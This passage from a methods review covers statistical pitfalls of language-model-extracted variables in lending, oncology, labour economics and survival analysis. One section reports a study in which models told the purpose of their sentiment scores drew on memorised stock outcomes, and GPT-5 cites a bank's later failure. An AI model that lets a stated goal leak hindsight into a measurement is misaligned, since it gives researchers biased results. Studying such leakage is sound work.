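The two versions also signalled risk differently. Officers wrote less about borrowers who later defaulted (164 words on average, against 210 for the others), while ChatGPT wrote more about them (406 against 354). The words "repay" and "loan" lowered the predicted risk in the model trained on officers' texts and raised it in the model trained on ChatGPT's. If the bank trained a model on officers' texts and later gave it ChatGPT's, some of these signals would shift its predictions in the wrong direction.

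### Survival predicted from cancer notes

In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce named variables, whereas the model in the loan study produced text. Llama 4 Scout, running on a German university hospital's own computers, read doctors' pre-treatment notes on 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. It listed other illnesses and the places where the cancer had spread, and answered seven yes/no questions, for example about pain and impaired mobility. It also scored physical condition and likelihood of survival, each from 0 to 100.

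The researchers predicted survival by training a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees. The table shows the C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first.

| Inputs | Lung cancer | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage alone | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Stage, age, sex (and tumour type for lung) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Plus a numerical representation of the whole text | 0.69 | 0.68 |
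| Plus the extracted features | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The second row is the fairer baseline because every hospital has its patients' age and sex. Compared with that baseline, the extracted features added 0.08 for lung cancer and 0.04 for colon cancer. Their lead over the whole-text representation for colon cancer could easily be due to chance.

For some patients, doctors had recorded the ECOG performance status, which rates how well someone copes with daily life, with higher numbers being worse. The physical-condition score correlated with this rating at −0.36 in 1,657 lung cancer patients and −0.42 in 195 colon cancer patients. The correlations are negative, as expected, but the two measures share only 13% to 18% of their variance. Errors in the doctors' ratings may explain some of the mismatch.

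Even so, the score was among the four most influential features for both cancers. The score can help predict survival as long as it is related to survival. But a researcher who used it in place of ECOG status to estimate how performance status affects survival would need the two to agree much more closely.

The yes/no answers also show that a feature can be useful for prediction but misleading as an explanation. After adjustment for stage, age and the other answers, lung cancer patients whom the model labelled "high-risk" died at a rate 29% *lower* than the rest. Even at the earliest stage, the model gave 73% of patients this label, which probably overlaps with other answers, such as the one about a complicated course of disease. The forest can use the label whether it is associated with higher or lower risk, but a doctor who saw it listed as a reason for a prediction would misunderstand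 it.

Kiermeyer and colleagues also looked for differences between groups. Experts checked the yes/no answers for 50 patients with each cancer, and the average F1 score was 0.73 for lung and 0.86 for colon. Accuracy and the C-index were similar across age, sex, stage and tumour type. But with 50 patients per cancer, the subgroups are small enough that sizeable differences could go unnoticed. The C-index within a group is also unaffected by a shift that applies equally to everyone in it. If the extractor scored every woman five points too low, the model would overstate their risk but still rank them in the same order.

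The researchers evaluated the random forest with ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the patients into training and test sets. Both sets therefore came from the same hospital, with the same note-taking habits and the same extractor. The results show how well the predictor works when none of these change.

### Replacing the extractor

Language models change often, and a hospital may replace its extractor without updating the downstream model. Suppose the old extractor has reliability λ₁ and the new one λ₂, both with classical error, and let Y = βX + ε as before, with every variable centered at its mean. The downstream model learned to multiply the old extracted value by λ₁β, and it now multiplies the new value, W₂, by the same coefficient.

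The *calibration slope* is the slope of a line fitted to actual outcomes plotted against predictions. It is 1 if predictions are right on average at every level, and above 1 if they are too close to the average. It equals the covariance of outcome and prediction divided by the variance of the prediction:

Cov(Y, λ₁βW₂) = λ₁β² Var(X)

Var(λ₁βW₂) = λ₁²β² Var(W₂) = λ₁²β² Var(X) / λ₂

Dividing the first line by the second leaves λ₂ / λ₁, the new reliability divided by the old.

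If an upgrade raises reliability from 0.70 to 0.95, the slope is 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36. Patients with a new score of 40 reach 41 on average, 19 points below the mean of 60. The old model still predicts 46, which is 14 points below the mean, and 19 / 14 = 1.36.

The share of the variance in true condition that the predictions fail to explain is

(1 − λ₁)² + λ₁²(1/λ₂ − 1) = 0.090 + 0.026 = 0.116.

The first term comes from the model's excessive caution and the second from the new extractor's remaining errors. The upgrade therefore reduces the unexplained share from 30% to about 12% without retraining, and retraining would reduce it to 5%.

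A drop from 0.95 to 0.70, for example when a model trained on careful hand entry starts to receive extracted values, gives a slope of 0.74. The predictions are then too extreme and leave 39% unexplained.

These formulas assume classical error. For other kinds of error, the calibration slope is the slope of the outcome on the new feature divided by its slope on the old one. For example, if the new extractor compresses the same patients' scores into half the range, the calibration slope doubles.

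### How many patients cross the threshold

An upgrade can make predictions more accurate on average but decisions worse. Suppose the hospital refers patients for physiotherapy if their predicted condition is below 46, which under the old extractor means a score below 40. The old scores have a standard deviation of 15. The table shows what happens to 10,000 patients.

| Extractor | Downstream model | Patients referred |
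|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 910 |
| New, same average score | Old | 600 |
| New, average score 5 points higher | Old | 260 |
| New, average score 5 points lower | Old | 1,220 |
| New | Retrained | 1,260 |

The retrained model refers more patients than the old system because more accurate scores identify more people whose condition is likely to be below 46. Without retraining, the new extractor leads to fewer than half as many referrals. If it also scores patients five points higher on average, the hospital misses about 1,000 of the 1,260. If it scores them five points lower, the two problems nearly cancel at this threshold, but the prediction for an average patient is still 3.5 points too low.

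A hospital that tracked only how well the model ranks patients would miss a constant shift in a predictor, because the shift leaves the order unchanged. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, simulated a million people whose predictor changed after a model had passed validation. Shifting the predictor by up to 0.3 standard deviations made predictions too high or too low on average but hardly affected the AUC. Random error lowered the AUC as well. In the worst scenario, the predictions were less accurate than giving everyone the average risk.

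They recommend simulating such changes before using a model, with a plausible range of errors from earlier studies. With a language model, the check can be more direct because both extractors can read the same documents.

### Upgrades and changing notes in practice

*What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's website, which extracts more than 20 fields from research papers. The team tested two replacement models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with identical instructions on 125 papers. The models gave the same main label to between 74% and 98% of papers, depending on the field. If each paper has one correct label per field, at least one model was wrong on 26% of papers in the field with the least agreement, so the models' average error rate there was at least 13%.

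The researchers had turned corrections from the papers' authors into 17 automatic checks. The two models each failed one check. A combined system, in which the larger model settled disagreements between the smaller model and a separate classifier, passed all 17. Megahed and colleagues advise checking a sample of old documents whenever the model changes and recording which model produced each value.

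The documents can also change. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which draft the clinical note from the conversation with the patient. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied rheumatology notes at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe. They write that vendors often don't announce updates. The update they studied made the drafts shorter and changed their structure, and doctors less often had to reorganise them or delete unnecessary material. Rheumatologists thought the notes had improved, but a predictor trained on the older notes would receive a different kind of text.

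Their monitor works by betting. It uses the notes so far to estimate how they may have changed, then bets that the next note will fit that estimate better than 30 notes from before the update do. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence of a change. If the alarm is set at 500 times the starting stake, false alarms occur at most about once every 500 notes on average. Monitors that kept revising their estimate detected the update much faster than those that always tested for the same kind of change.

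Simpler checks would also detect the changes in the hospital example. With 100 notes, the average score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a five-point shift would be easy to detect. The more accurate extractor would also reduce the standard deviation of the scores from 15 to about 13. Waiting for outcomes takes longer. For example, the bank in the loan study counted a loan as defaulted only when payment was 90 days late.

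The hospital cannot tell from any of these checks whether the extractor has changed or the patients have become sicker. It can find out by rerunning the current extractor on a fixed set of old notes at regular intervals. Because the notes stay the same, any systematic change in the scores comes from the extractor.

If the extractor has changed, the hospital has several options:

- It can go back to the old version, if the vendor still offers it.
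- It can recalibrate the predictions. Luijken and colleagues tested a diabetes model that predicted about twice as many cases as occurred. Adjusting its baseline risk brought the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 0.47 to 1.02. This kind of adjustment also corrects a constant shift, but a slope of 1.36 needs a second correction.
- It can have the new extractor read all the training documents again and retrain the model. The outcomes are already known, so the main cost is computing time. A model with many features usually needs this, because an upgrade may improve some features more than others and so change how much weight each deserves.

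Mixing old and new extracted values in one training set would give a model that fits neither. Extracting features from the old documents again doesn't help if new documents are written differently, as with the AI scribe. In that case, the hospital has to collect outcomes for patients with the new kind of note.

### Features that the language model invents

Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, had a language model decide what to extract, which people had done in the cancer study. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-5.4 proposed about 90 features, each with a name, a description and a list of allowed values. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, then assigned each text a value for every feature. The selection procedure added the feature that raised the predictor's AUC most, then the next best, up to ten features. Before each new round, GPT-5.4 received pairs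 of cases that the predictor had ranked in the wrong order and was asked to find features that separate them.

| What the model predicts | Ordinary variables | Plus ten invented features | Plus a numerical representation of the text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter project reaches its goal | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.757 |
| Readers find a book review helpful | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.820 |
| Programming question is of high quality | 0.854 | 0.932 | 0.951 |

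Both researchers work for the advertising company Teads, which also tried the method in its live click-prediction system. In one test, the method raised gross revenue by 6.6%, so the gains weren't limited to the data used to select the features.

Barlier and Skrlj do not report comparing the extracted values with human labels, and for many of the features this would be hard to do. The most influential Kickstarter feature was how specific the main noun in the project's title is, and careful readers could disagree about that. Without an agreed true value, the feature has no reliability ratio and is defined only by what GPT-4.1-nano returns. Those values are enough for prediction, but a different extractor would produce a different feature.

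Selecting features by predictive gain also favours those whose errors correlate with the outcome. Suppose two candidate features are both meant to record whether a review examines its book closely. One has random errors, while the other is usually "yes" for polished reviews, which readers find helpful. The second gives the higher AUC, so the procedure keeps it.

An extraction error that helps the predictor can still make its explanations false. Barlier and Skrlj break each prediction down into the contributions of its features, and in one example a book review's "deep" inspection counted towards its predicted helpfulness. If the extractor was responding to polished writing instead of depth, this explanation would be false, although the prediction might still be correct. The breakdown traces a prediction back only to the extracted values, so someone still has to compare those values with the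 text.

A feature can also mislead when it is extracted without error. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini et al., 2026) describes an earlier automated method that looked for signs of party membership in speeches to the US Congress. It selected "I ask unanimous consent" as a sign of a Republican speaker. The phrase is typical of the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, it indicated a Democratic speaker.

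Sengupta and colleagues' method first found the same pattern, then rejected it after accounting for the session. Data scientists reviewed what each method had accepted and judged fewer than 5% of this method's findings to be false, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods.

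## Economic regressions on variables produced by a language model

The bank and the hospital wanted forecasts, and a trained predictor can compensate for an extractor's errors as long as those errors stay the same. Economists often want the coefficient itself, to learn how much a share price rises after good news or whether employment falls in jobs that AI can do.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set separate conditions for using a language model in forecasting and in estimation. They treat the model as a black box because researchers rarely know its training data and can't reliably predict where it will fail. For a forecast, there must be no *training leakage*, meaning no overlap between the researcher's test documents and the model's training text. For an estimate, the researcher needs a validation sample unless the model labels every document exactly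 as a careful human reader would.

### Forecasts from memory

A model that has read that a bill became law can recall the outcome instead of predicting it, so a test on old bills overstates how well it would do on next year's. The size of the overstatement depends on how much better the model does on documents it has seen and how many of them are in the test.

Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and asked whether each would pass. It was right about 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. These accuracy figures alone are weak evidence that it can predict passage, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time.

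The better evidence comes from a second test, in which GPT-4o saw the first half of each description and had to write the rest. It reproduced 344 descriptions exactly. Some bill titles follow a formula, so a few of these may be good guesses, but the model also completed 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 word for word. When told to ignore everything after the document's date, it still completed 330 bill descriptions and 73 headlines. Ludwig and colleagues also cite a 2024 test by Sarkar and Vafa, in which Llama 2 had to use earnings calls from September to November 2019 to name the risks facing companies. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

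Several designs rule out leakage. A researcher can take a model with published weights and test it only on documents written after its release, or use confidential documents that never entered a public collection. A researcher can also draw a random sample from a known collection, but the measured accuracy then applies only to that collection. Closed models are harder to use safely because their makers don't disclose the training data and may keep updating the model.

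### Why accuracy doesn't settle the bias

For an estimate, the important question is whether the extractor's errors are related to the other variables in the regression. The simplest case has an extracted outcome and a yes/no regressor. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Democrats sponsor more health bills than Republicans, and a language model decides which bills are about health. The regression slope is the difference between the two parties' averages:

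slope = (average label, Democrats) − (average label, Republicans)

Each label is the true value plus an error, so the slope splits into two parts:

slope = true gap + (average error, Democrats − average error, Republicans)

The formula doesn't include the average error over all bills. Suppose each party sponsors 5,000 bills, of which 600 of the Democrats' and 400 of the Republicans' are about health, a true gap of 4 percentage points. The extractor misses 100 of the Democrats' health bills and wrongly labels 100 of the Republicans' other bills as health bills. It still counts 1,000 health bills in total, so its average error is zero, and it labels 98% of the bills correctly. But it counts 500 for each party, so the measured gap is zero. If it instead missed 100 of the Republicans' health bills and wrongly added 100 of the Democrats' other bills, the measured gap would be 8 points.

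For any set of regressors, the bias equals the slopes from regressing the extraction error on those regressors. Ludwig and colleagues trace this result to Bound and co-authors (1994). They also prove that limiting the size of the errors limits the bias but does not remove it, because errors within the limit can still be correlated with the regressors. A plug-in estimate is therefore free of this bias in every possible regression only if the extractor makes no errors.

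The second case has the extracted label as the regressor. Let X be the true yes/no value, W the extracted one, and Y = a + βX + ε. The slope of Y on W is the average of Y where W = 1 minus its average where W = 0. Substituting for Y gives

slope = β × [P(X = 1 | W = 1) − P(X = 1 | W = 0)] + [average ε where W = 1 − average ε where W = 0].

The first bracket is PPV + NPV − 1, the shrinkage factor from the night-shift example. The second is zero if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, and otherwise it can be positive or negative.

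For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 headlines are good news for a company. Good news raises the next day's return by 1 percentage point on average, and other headlines have an average return of zero. The extractor misses 40 of the good headlines and marks 40 others as good, so its average error is again zero. The table compares errors unrelated to returns with errors correlated with them.

| Headlines | Number | Average return, unrelated errors | Average return, related errors |
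|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, marked good | 160 | 1.0% | 1.25% |
| Good news, missed | 40 | 1.0% | 0% |
| Other news, marked good | 40 | 0% | 1.9% |
| Other news, marked other | 760 | 0% | −0.1% |
| Estimated effect of good news | | 0.75 points | 1.475 points |

The true effect is 1 point in both columns, and the extractor makes the same number of each kind of error. In the last column it tends to mark a headline as good when the share price went up, which inflates the estimate by nearly half. A model that has memorized share price movements from its training data could make errors like these.

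### One set of headlines, 45 sets of labels

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in practice by changing only the model or the prompt. They had five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, label 2019 headlines about 6,000 listed companies as positive, negative or neutral for the company. Each model received nine prompts. Two differed only in the format of the answer, four added a persona such as "expert in finance", and three asked the model to think carefully or explain itself.

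They then regressed the companies' returns over the next one, five and ten days on each set of labels. The coefficients differed in size, in statistical significance and often in sign. The same happened with the congressional bills, where four models labelled each bill's policy topic and the regressors were facts about the sponsor, such as party and voting record. With so many sets of labels available, a researcher could choose, deliberately or not, the one that gives the desired result.

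The variation proves that many of the labels are wrong, because the same headlines can't support all the coefficients, but it doesn't show which set of labels is best. Ludwig and colleagues could check the labels for the bills, because trained annotators had already assigned each bill to one of 20 policy areas. In most specifications, the plug-in estimate was substantially biased when measured against these human labels, and a correction based on 250 of them removed the bias.

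Averaging over prompts does not replace such labels, because one model's errors are probably correlated across prompts, as Ludwig and colleagues point out. Errors are often correlated across models too.

### How exposed is a job to AI?

Human labels are much harder to get when there is no agreed true value. Labour economists face this problem with *exposure scores*, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In an influential 2024 study from OpenAI, GPT-4 applied a scoring rubric to descriptions of job tasks. Researchers now use difference-in-differences to compare changes in employment between highly exposed and less exposed occupations.

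*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the same rubric to the same tasks with three newer models. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study by Yin's university, Northwestern, lists the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, alongside the original GPT-4. Depending on the model, AI could affect 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, and 3% to 51% of occupations are at high risk. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, economists are 10% exposed by GPT-4's scores, just over 50% by GPT-5's and 80% by Claude's.

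If one model's exposure scores were exactly 3.6 times another's, the coefficient per point of exposure would be 3.6 times smaller, but the estimated effect on any occupation would be the same. The sign of the coefficient can change only if the scores differ by more than a scale factor and a constant shift, which can happen when the models rank occupations differently. Claude 4.5, for example, rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them much lower. If accountants lose jobs while other occupations gain them, Claude's scores pull the estimated effect of AI down and Gemini's pull it up, even though the employment data are the same.

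In regressions on individual workers, Yin and colleagues found that the size of the coefficient varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the scoring. Across counties, changing the model turned a significant negative estimate into an insignificant positive one. The positive estimate is too imprecise to show that AI created jobs, but the choice of model would have determined whether a researcher reported job losses.

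*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) gives a more stable comparison. It relates employment after 2022 to six exposure measures, four of them from language models. Those four and a fifth, by Felten and co-authors, all gave significant negative coefficients, between −0.262 and −0.197. Only Webb's measure, based on the text of patents, gave a positive coefficient (+0.023), which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's method treats Webb's measure as a different concept and combines the other five. In these regressions, the choice of language model changed the size of the effect by up to a third but not its sign.

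Newer models agree more with each other. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 scored 17,951 pairs of occupations and tasks on a single rubric. Their average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and the reported correlations between their occupation scores were about 0.97. Yin and colleagues used a different rubric, so clearer instructions may explain part of the higher agreement. Models can also agree and still be wrong, as with the covenants that four extractors missed.

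Some disagreement between older and newer models may reflect changes in AI rather than error. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages the scores of eight models, which agreed only moderately on the level of exposure. Earlier models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than later ones. If a model scores tasks by what AI of its own time can do, its score can be correct and still be out of date a year later. A regression that combines scores from different years would then mix changes in AI with changes in the model used for scoring.

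Yin and co-authors call the whole approach circular, because the technology under study is also the measuring tool. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) argues that researchers should measure exposure with evidence-based methods and not rely on a language model's prior beliefs alone. Records of how people use AI are one source of evidence, but the results depend on which platform the records come from. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), Yin and Burhan Ogut show that the choice of platform shifts the estimated employment effect by 42% to 93%, and that data from different Anthropic services gave estimates with opposite signs.

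Yin and co-authors recommend reporting results from several models. This shows readers how fragile a finding is, but not which result to believe. Ludwig and colleagues consider defining the concept as whatever a given model returns, which makes the plug-in estimate correct by definition. They object that economists care about the exposure of jobs, not GPT-4's rating of it, and that every new model would call every published result into question again.

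### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

The output of an ordinary regression does not show these biases. Battaglia and colleagues prove that when extraction errors are small, the usual standard errors stay correct but the confidence interval is centred in the wrong place, so a 95% interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

One simulation has 25,000 observations, a yes/no regressor with a true effect of 2, and labels that are wrong 1.2% of the time. The label errors shrink the estimated effect to about 1.95. The shrinkage factor is PPV + NPV − 1, where PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" labels that are correct. The bias is only 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval contains the true value in about 5% of the simulations.

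Collecting more data makes this worse. The table applies the standard formulas to their set-up at different sample sizes.

| Observations | Typical 95% interval | Intervals that contain the true effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.95 ± 0.14 | 89% |
| 5,000 | 1.95 ± 0.06 | 67% |
| 25,000 | 1.95 ± 0.03 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 1.95 ± 0.01 | almost none |

Battaglia and colleagues show that, when labels have small error rates, the damage to the confidence interval depends on the false-positive rate (here the share of all documents that the extractor wrongly marks "yes") multiplied by the square root of the sample size. A researcher who quadruples the number of documents must therefore halve the false-positive rate to keep the interval as reliable as before. They suggest reporting this product next to the results. In the simulation, the product is only about 0.9.

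Most people checking an extractor would accept a 1.2% error rate, but whether it matters depends on the research question. An estimate of 1.95 is fine if the researcher wants to know whether the effect is roughly 2 or roughly 1. The error becomes a problem when someone tests a precise hypothesis or studies a small difference between two effects.

In their main application to labels, Battaglia and colleagues used a large collection of online job advertisements in which a language model, trained on thousands of human labels, had marked those offering remote work. Within occupations, remote jobs generally advertised higher wages. They then estimated the false-positive rate from hand-checked advertisements and used it to correct the coefficients. Most of the original estimates fell outside the corrected 95% intervals, even though the classifier was highly accurate.

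The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to pay once the true label is known. This assumption can fail for job advertisements. In Farahat's sample of LinkedIn postings, the remote jobs that the model missed paid more than those it found. The corrected intervals would then also be centered on the wrong value.

### A correction without reference labels

Some errors come from having too little text rather than from misreading it, and researchers can correct those without reading any documents by hand. For example, the index of economic policy uncertainty by Baker, Bloom and Davis counts the newspaper articles each month that contain certain terms. Suppose the true share of articles about uncertainty varies from month to month around an average of 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the researcher has 100 articles a month, sampling adds noise with a standard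 deviation of about 3 points. Half of the variance in the measured share is then noise, so the reliability ratio is 0.50 and the estimated effect of uncertainty on investment is half its true size. With 1,000 articles a month, the ratio is 0.91.

The researcher knows the number of articles, and so knows how noisy each month's share is. Battaglia and colleagues use this in what they call the one-step strategy. Instead of computing the shares first and running the regression afterwards, the researcher writes down one joint model with three parts:

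- how the article counts arise from the true share in each month
- how the outcome depends on the true share
- how the true share varies between months

A computer then estimates everything together, considering many possible values of each month's true share and weighting them by how well they fit both the counts and the outcome. The uncertainty about the share therefore carries over into the coefficient. In simulations with text data, the estimates appeared unbiased, and the intervals had the right width and centre.

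Battaglia and colleagues also compared one-step and two-step estimates on a published study that inferred chief executives' management styles from a survey of how they spent their time, and related those styles to company performance. With the full survey, the estimates were fairly close. When the researchers kept only 10% of the information on each executive, the estimates differed much more, while the widths of the intervals remained similar.

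The method depends on a correct description of how the errors arise. Random sampling of articles produces errors with a known distribution, but the distribution of a language model's misreadings is unknown. Battaglia and colleagues can account for misclassification if its rates are the same for every observation, but real extractors miss more in long documents or in certain years. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet build a credible statistical model of these errors, so they insist on a validation sample.

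### Telling the extractor what its scores are for

Leakage can affect more than forecasts. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) shows how a model's memory of the outcome can enter a variable that should describe only the text.

For every month from January 2022 to December 2024, GPT-4o-mini read the latest earnings call of each S&P 500 company and scored the company's business sentiment between −1 and 1. It did this with two versions of the prompt, using the same transcripts. The prompts were identical except that one included an extra sentence stating that the score would later help to predict the company's stock returns for that month.

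Each month, Cao and colleagues compared the returns of the highest-scoring fifth of companies with those of the lowest-scoring fifth. They split the results at 1 October 2023 because that is GPT-4o-mini's knowledge cutoff.

| Gap in monthly returns between highest and lowest scores | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosed the purpose | 1.55 points | 2.27 points |
| Prompt did not disclose it | 1.07 points | 2.24 points |
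| Difference | 0.48 points | 0.03 points |

The advantage from the extra sentence disappeared after the cutoff, when the returns could no longer have been in the model's training data. If the sentence had helped the model read transcripts better, the advantage would have continued. In a regression, the additional predictive effect of the scores from the purpose-disclosing prompt was 0.68 before the cutoff and zero after it, whereas the coefficient on the other scores was 1.28 before and 1.27 after. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model scored the competition that companies faced and the regression predicted their earnings.

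This error is differential, because two companies whose managers sounded equally confident can receive different scores if one company's shares later rose, as in the last column of the headline example. The regression then overstates how much investors could have learned from the call. Preregistering the analysis wouldn't prevent this bias, because it arises even in a single run with a single prompt.

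Because GPT-5 writes out its reasoning, Cao and colleagues could see the process directly in one case. They asked for the sentiment of First Republic, an American bank, in April 2023. The regulator seized the bank on 1 May. When told the purpose, GPT-5 referred to the bank's "failure on May 1, 2023" and gave a score of −0.55. When not told, it discussed only the transcript and gave 0.3. The lower score may well better describe a bank that was close to collapse, but it doesn't measure what the managers said. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it fits the pattern in the returns.

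Leaving the purpose out of the prompt is not always enough. When the scoring prompt followed a short exchange about whether sentiment scores predict stock returns, the additional effect before the cutoff was 0.71, as large as with open disclosure. Researchers who discuss their project with a chatbot and then have it score documents in the same conversation could accidentally produce the same effect. Cao and colleagues also tried a warning in the prompt that told the model to look for hindsight in its own reasoning and lower its score accordingly, but this only reduced the effect from 0.68 to 0.37.

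Gemini 2.5, whose knowledge ends in January 2025, showed the same pattern as GPT-4o-mini. The evidence is limited, however, because the period after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff covers only 15 months and the test for a change at the cutoff is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046). Even the neutral prompt included the company's ticker symbol and the date, so the model could have recalled the returns without being told a purpose. The stable coefficient of about 1.28 suggests that it made little use of the ticker and date.

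Cao and colleagues advise researchers to keep their purpose out of the whole conversation with the model and to check results on data from after its training cutoff. An economist who studies the 1990s has no such data. Ludwig and colleagues mention an alternative, a language model trained only on dated text from before the events in question, so that it cannot have memorized the outcome.

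## Hazard ratios estimated from AI-extracted cancer records

An economist who has a model label headlines can check some of them by hand. Cancer researchers often can't do this, because they buy the extracted variables from a company and never see the patients' notes. One such vendor is Flatiron Health (2026), an affiliate of the drug company Roche. Its network covers more than 5 million patients, and about 80% of the information in such records is free text or images, as the Flatiron oncologist Cohen (2025) writes in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*

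The vendor has experts read a sample of records by hand, compares their values with the extracted ones, and reports accuracy figures such as sensitivity and specificity. The researcher gets these figures and the extracted variables for all patients, but not the sample itself. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) shows that the researcher can still remove most of the bias from a survival analysis if the vendor reports different figures from the usual ones.

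### The hazard ratio and the Cox model

The *hazard* is the rate at which patients who are still alive die at a given moment. A *hazard ratio* of 2 for brain metastases (tumours that have spread to the brain) means that, at any time, patients with them die at twice the rate of patients without them. Hazards can also be defined for other events, such as relapse.

Researchers usually estimate hazard ratios with the *Cox proportional hazards model*:

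hazard at time t = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

The X's are patient characteristics, or *covariates*. The baseline hazard λ₀(t) can rise and fall freely over time, but each covariate multiplies it by a constant factor. For a yes/no covariate that factor is exp(β), so a coefficient of 0.69 corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 2.

The method estimates the coefficients by comparing each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that moment, a group called the *risk set*. If three patients remain and one has brain metastases, a hazard ratio of 2 gives that patient a 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 50% chance of being the next to die. The baseline hazard cancels out of this fraction. The software finds the coefficients that make the observed order of deaths most likely. A patient who leaves the study alive stays in the risk set until leaving.

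Because high-risk patients tend to die first, the risk set changes over time. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) explains that this can bias a hazard ratio, even in a randomised trial, if the model omits a variable that affects survival. Extraction errors cause a related problem because they leave the model with incomplete information about patients' true characteristics.

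### Correcting the coefficients with a calibration matrix

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have brain metastases, with a true hazard ratio of 2. An extractor finds 160 of the 200 and wrongly marks 40 others as having them. Of the patients it marks "yes", 80% have metastases, compared with 5% of those it marks "no". The difference, 0.75, is the slope of a regression of the true value on the extracted one, the same factor as PPV + NPV − 1 in the night-shift example. The plug-in coefficient is therefore about 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.52, which gives a hazard ratio of 1.68. A researcher who knows the slope can divide 0.52 by 0.75 to recover the true coefficient of 0.69, which gives a hazard ratio of 2.

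With several covariates, one slope each is not enough. Half of the 1,000 patients are frail, which the records state correctly, and metastases are equally common among frail and fit patients. A second extractor also finds 160 of the 200 cases and wrongly adds 40, but it misses only frail patients and invents metastases only in fit ones. Regressing true metastases on both extracted covariates now gives

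true metastases ≈ −0.02 + 0.78 × extracted metastases + 0.125 × frailty.

Among patients with the same label, frail ones are more likely to have metastases, so the Cox model attributes part of the metastases' effect to frailty, much as part of the income effect was attributed to schooling in the childcare example. The frailty coefficient rises by 0.125 × 0.69 = 0.087. If frailty had no effect, it would still appear to raise the hazard by 9%.

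Sondhi's method collects all these slopes in a *calibration matrix*, B. The vendor regresses each true covariate on all the extracted ones, and each regression supplies one row of B. For each patient, the best guess of the true covariates X from the extracted covariates X* is then a + BX*, where a is a set of constants. Putting this guess into the Cox model gives

βᵀ(a + BX*) = βᵀa + (Bᵀβ)ᵀX*.

The term βᵀa is the same for every patient, so it cancels out like the baseline hazard. What remains is an ordinary Cox model on the extracted covariates with coefficients Bᵀβ. The plug-in coefficients β* are therefore approximately Bᵀβ, and the researcher recovers the true ones by multiplying by the inverse:

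β ≈ (Bᵀ)⁻¹β*.

This works on the output of any standard Cox software, and errors in different covariates may be correlated.

Sondhi's appendix applies the method to MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients, with death in hospital as the event. The covariates were age, sex, diabetes, the lung disease COPD, and the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. Sondhi left age and sex untouched, added random noise to SOFA, and flipped about 15% of the diabetes and COPD entries, with a shared factor that made the flips correlated. A validation sample of 500 patients gave a matrix B in which the plug-in coefficient for COPD is approximately

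0.55 × true COPD coefficient + 0.40 × true SOFA coefficient + 0.04 × true diabetes coefficient.

If the true coefficients were 0.20 for COPD, 0.10 for each SOFA point and zero for diabetes, the plug-in coefficient for COPD would be 0.15. Dividing it by 0.55 would give 0.27, which is too high because part of the 0.15 comes from the effect of SOFA. Correcting with the matrix separates the effect of SOFA from that of COPD.

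In the study sample of 5,000 patients, the confidence interval for the uncorrected SOFA coefficient did not include the value from the clean data, and the correction brought every coefficient closer to its clean value. The experiment used real patients but artificial errors, so it can't show how well the correction handles a language model's actual mistakes.

### Conditions for the correction

The method requires non-differential errors. Sondhi justifies this by assuming that the extractor uses only what the record contains about the covariates. Medical records may still not meet this requirement. If patients who are declining have more scans and longer notes, an extractor has more chances to find their metastases than to find metastases in patients who stay well. The error is then differential, and B can't correct it because the vendor calculates B without using outcomes.

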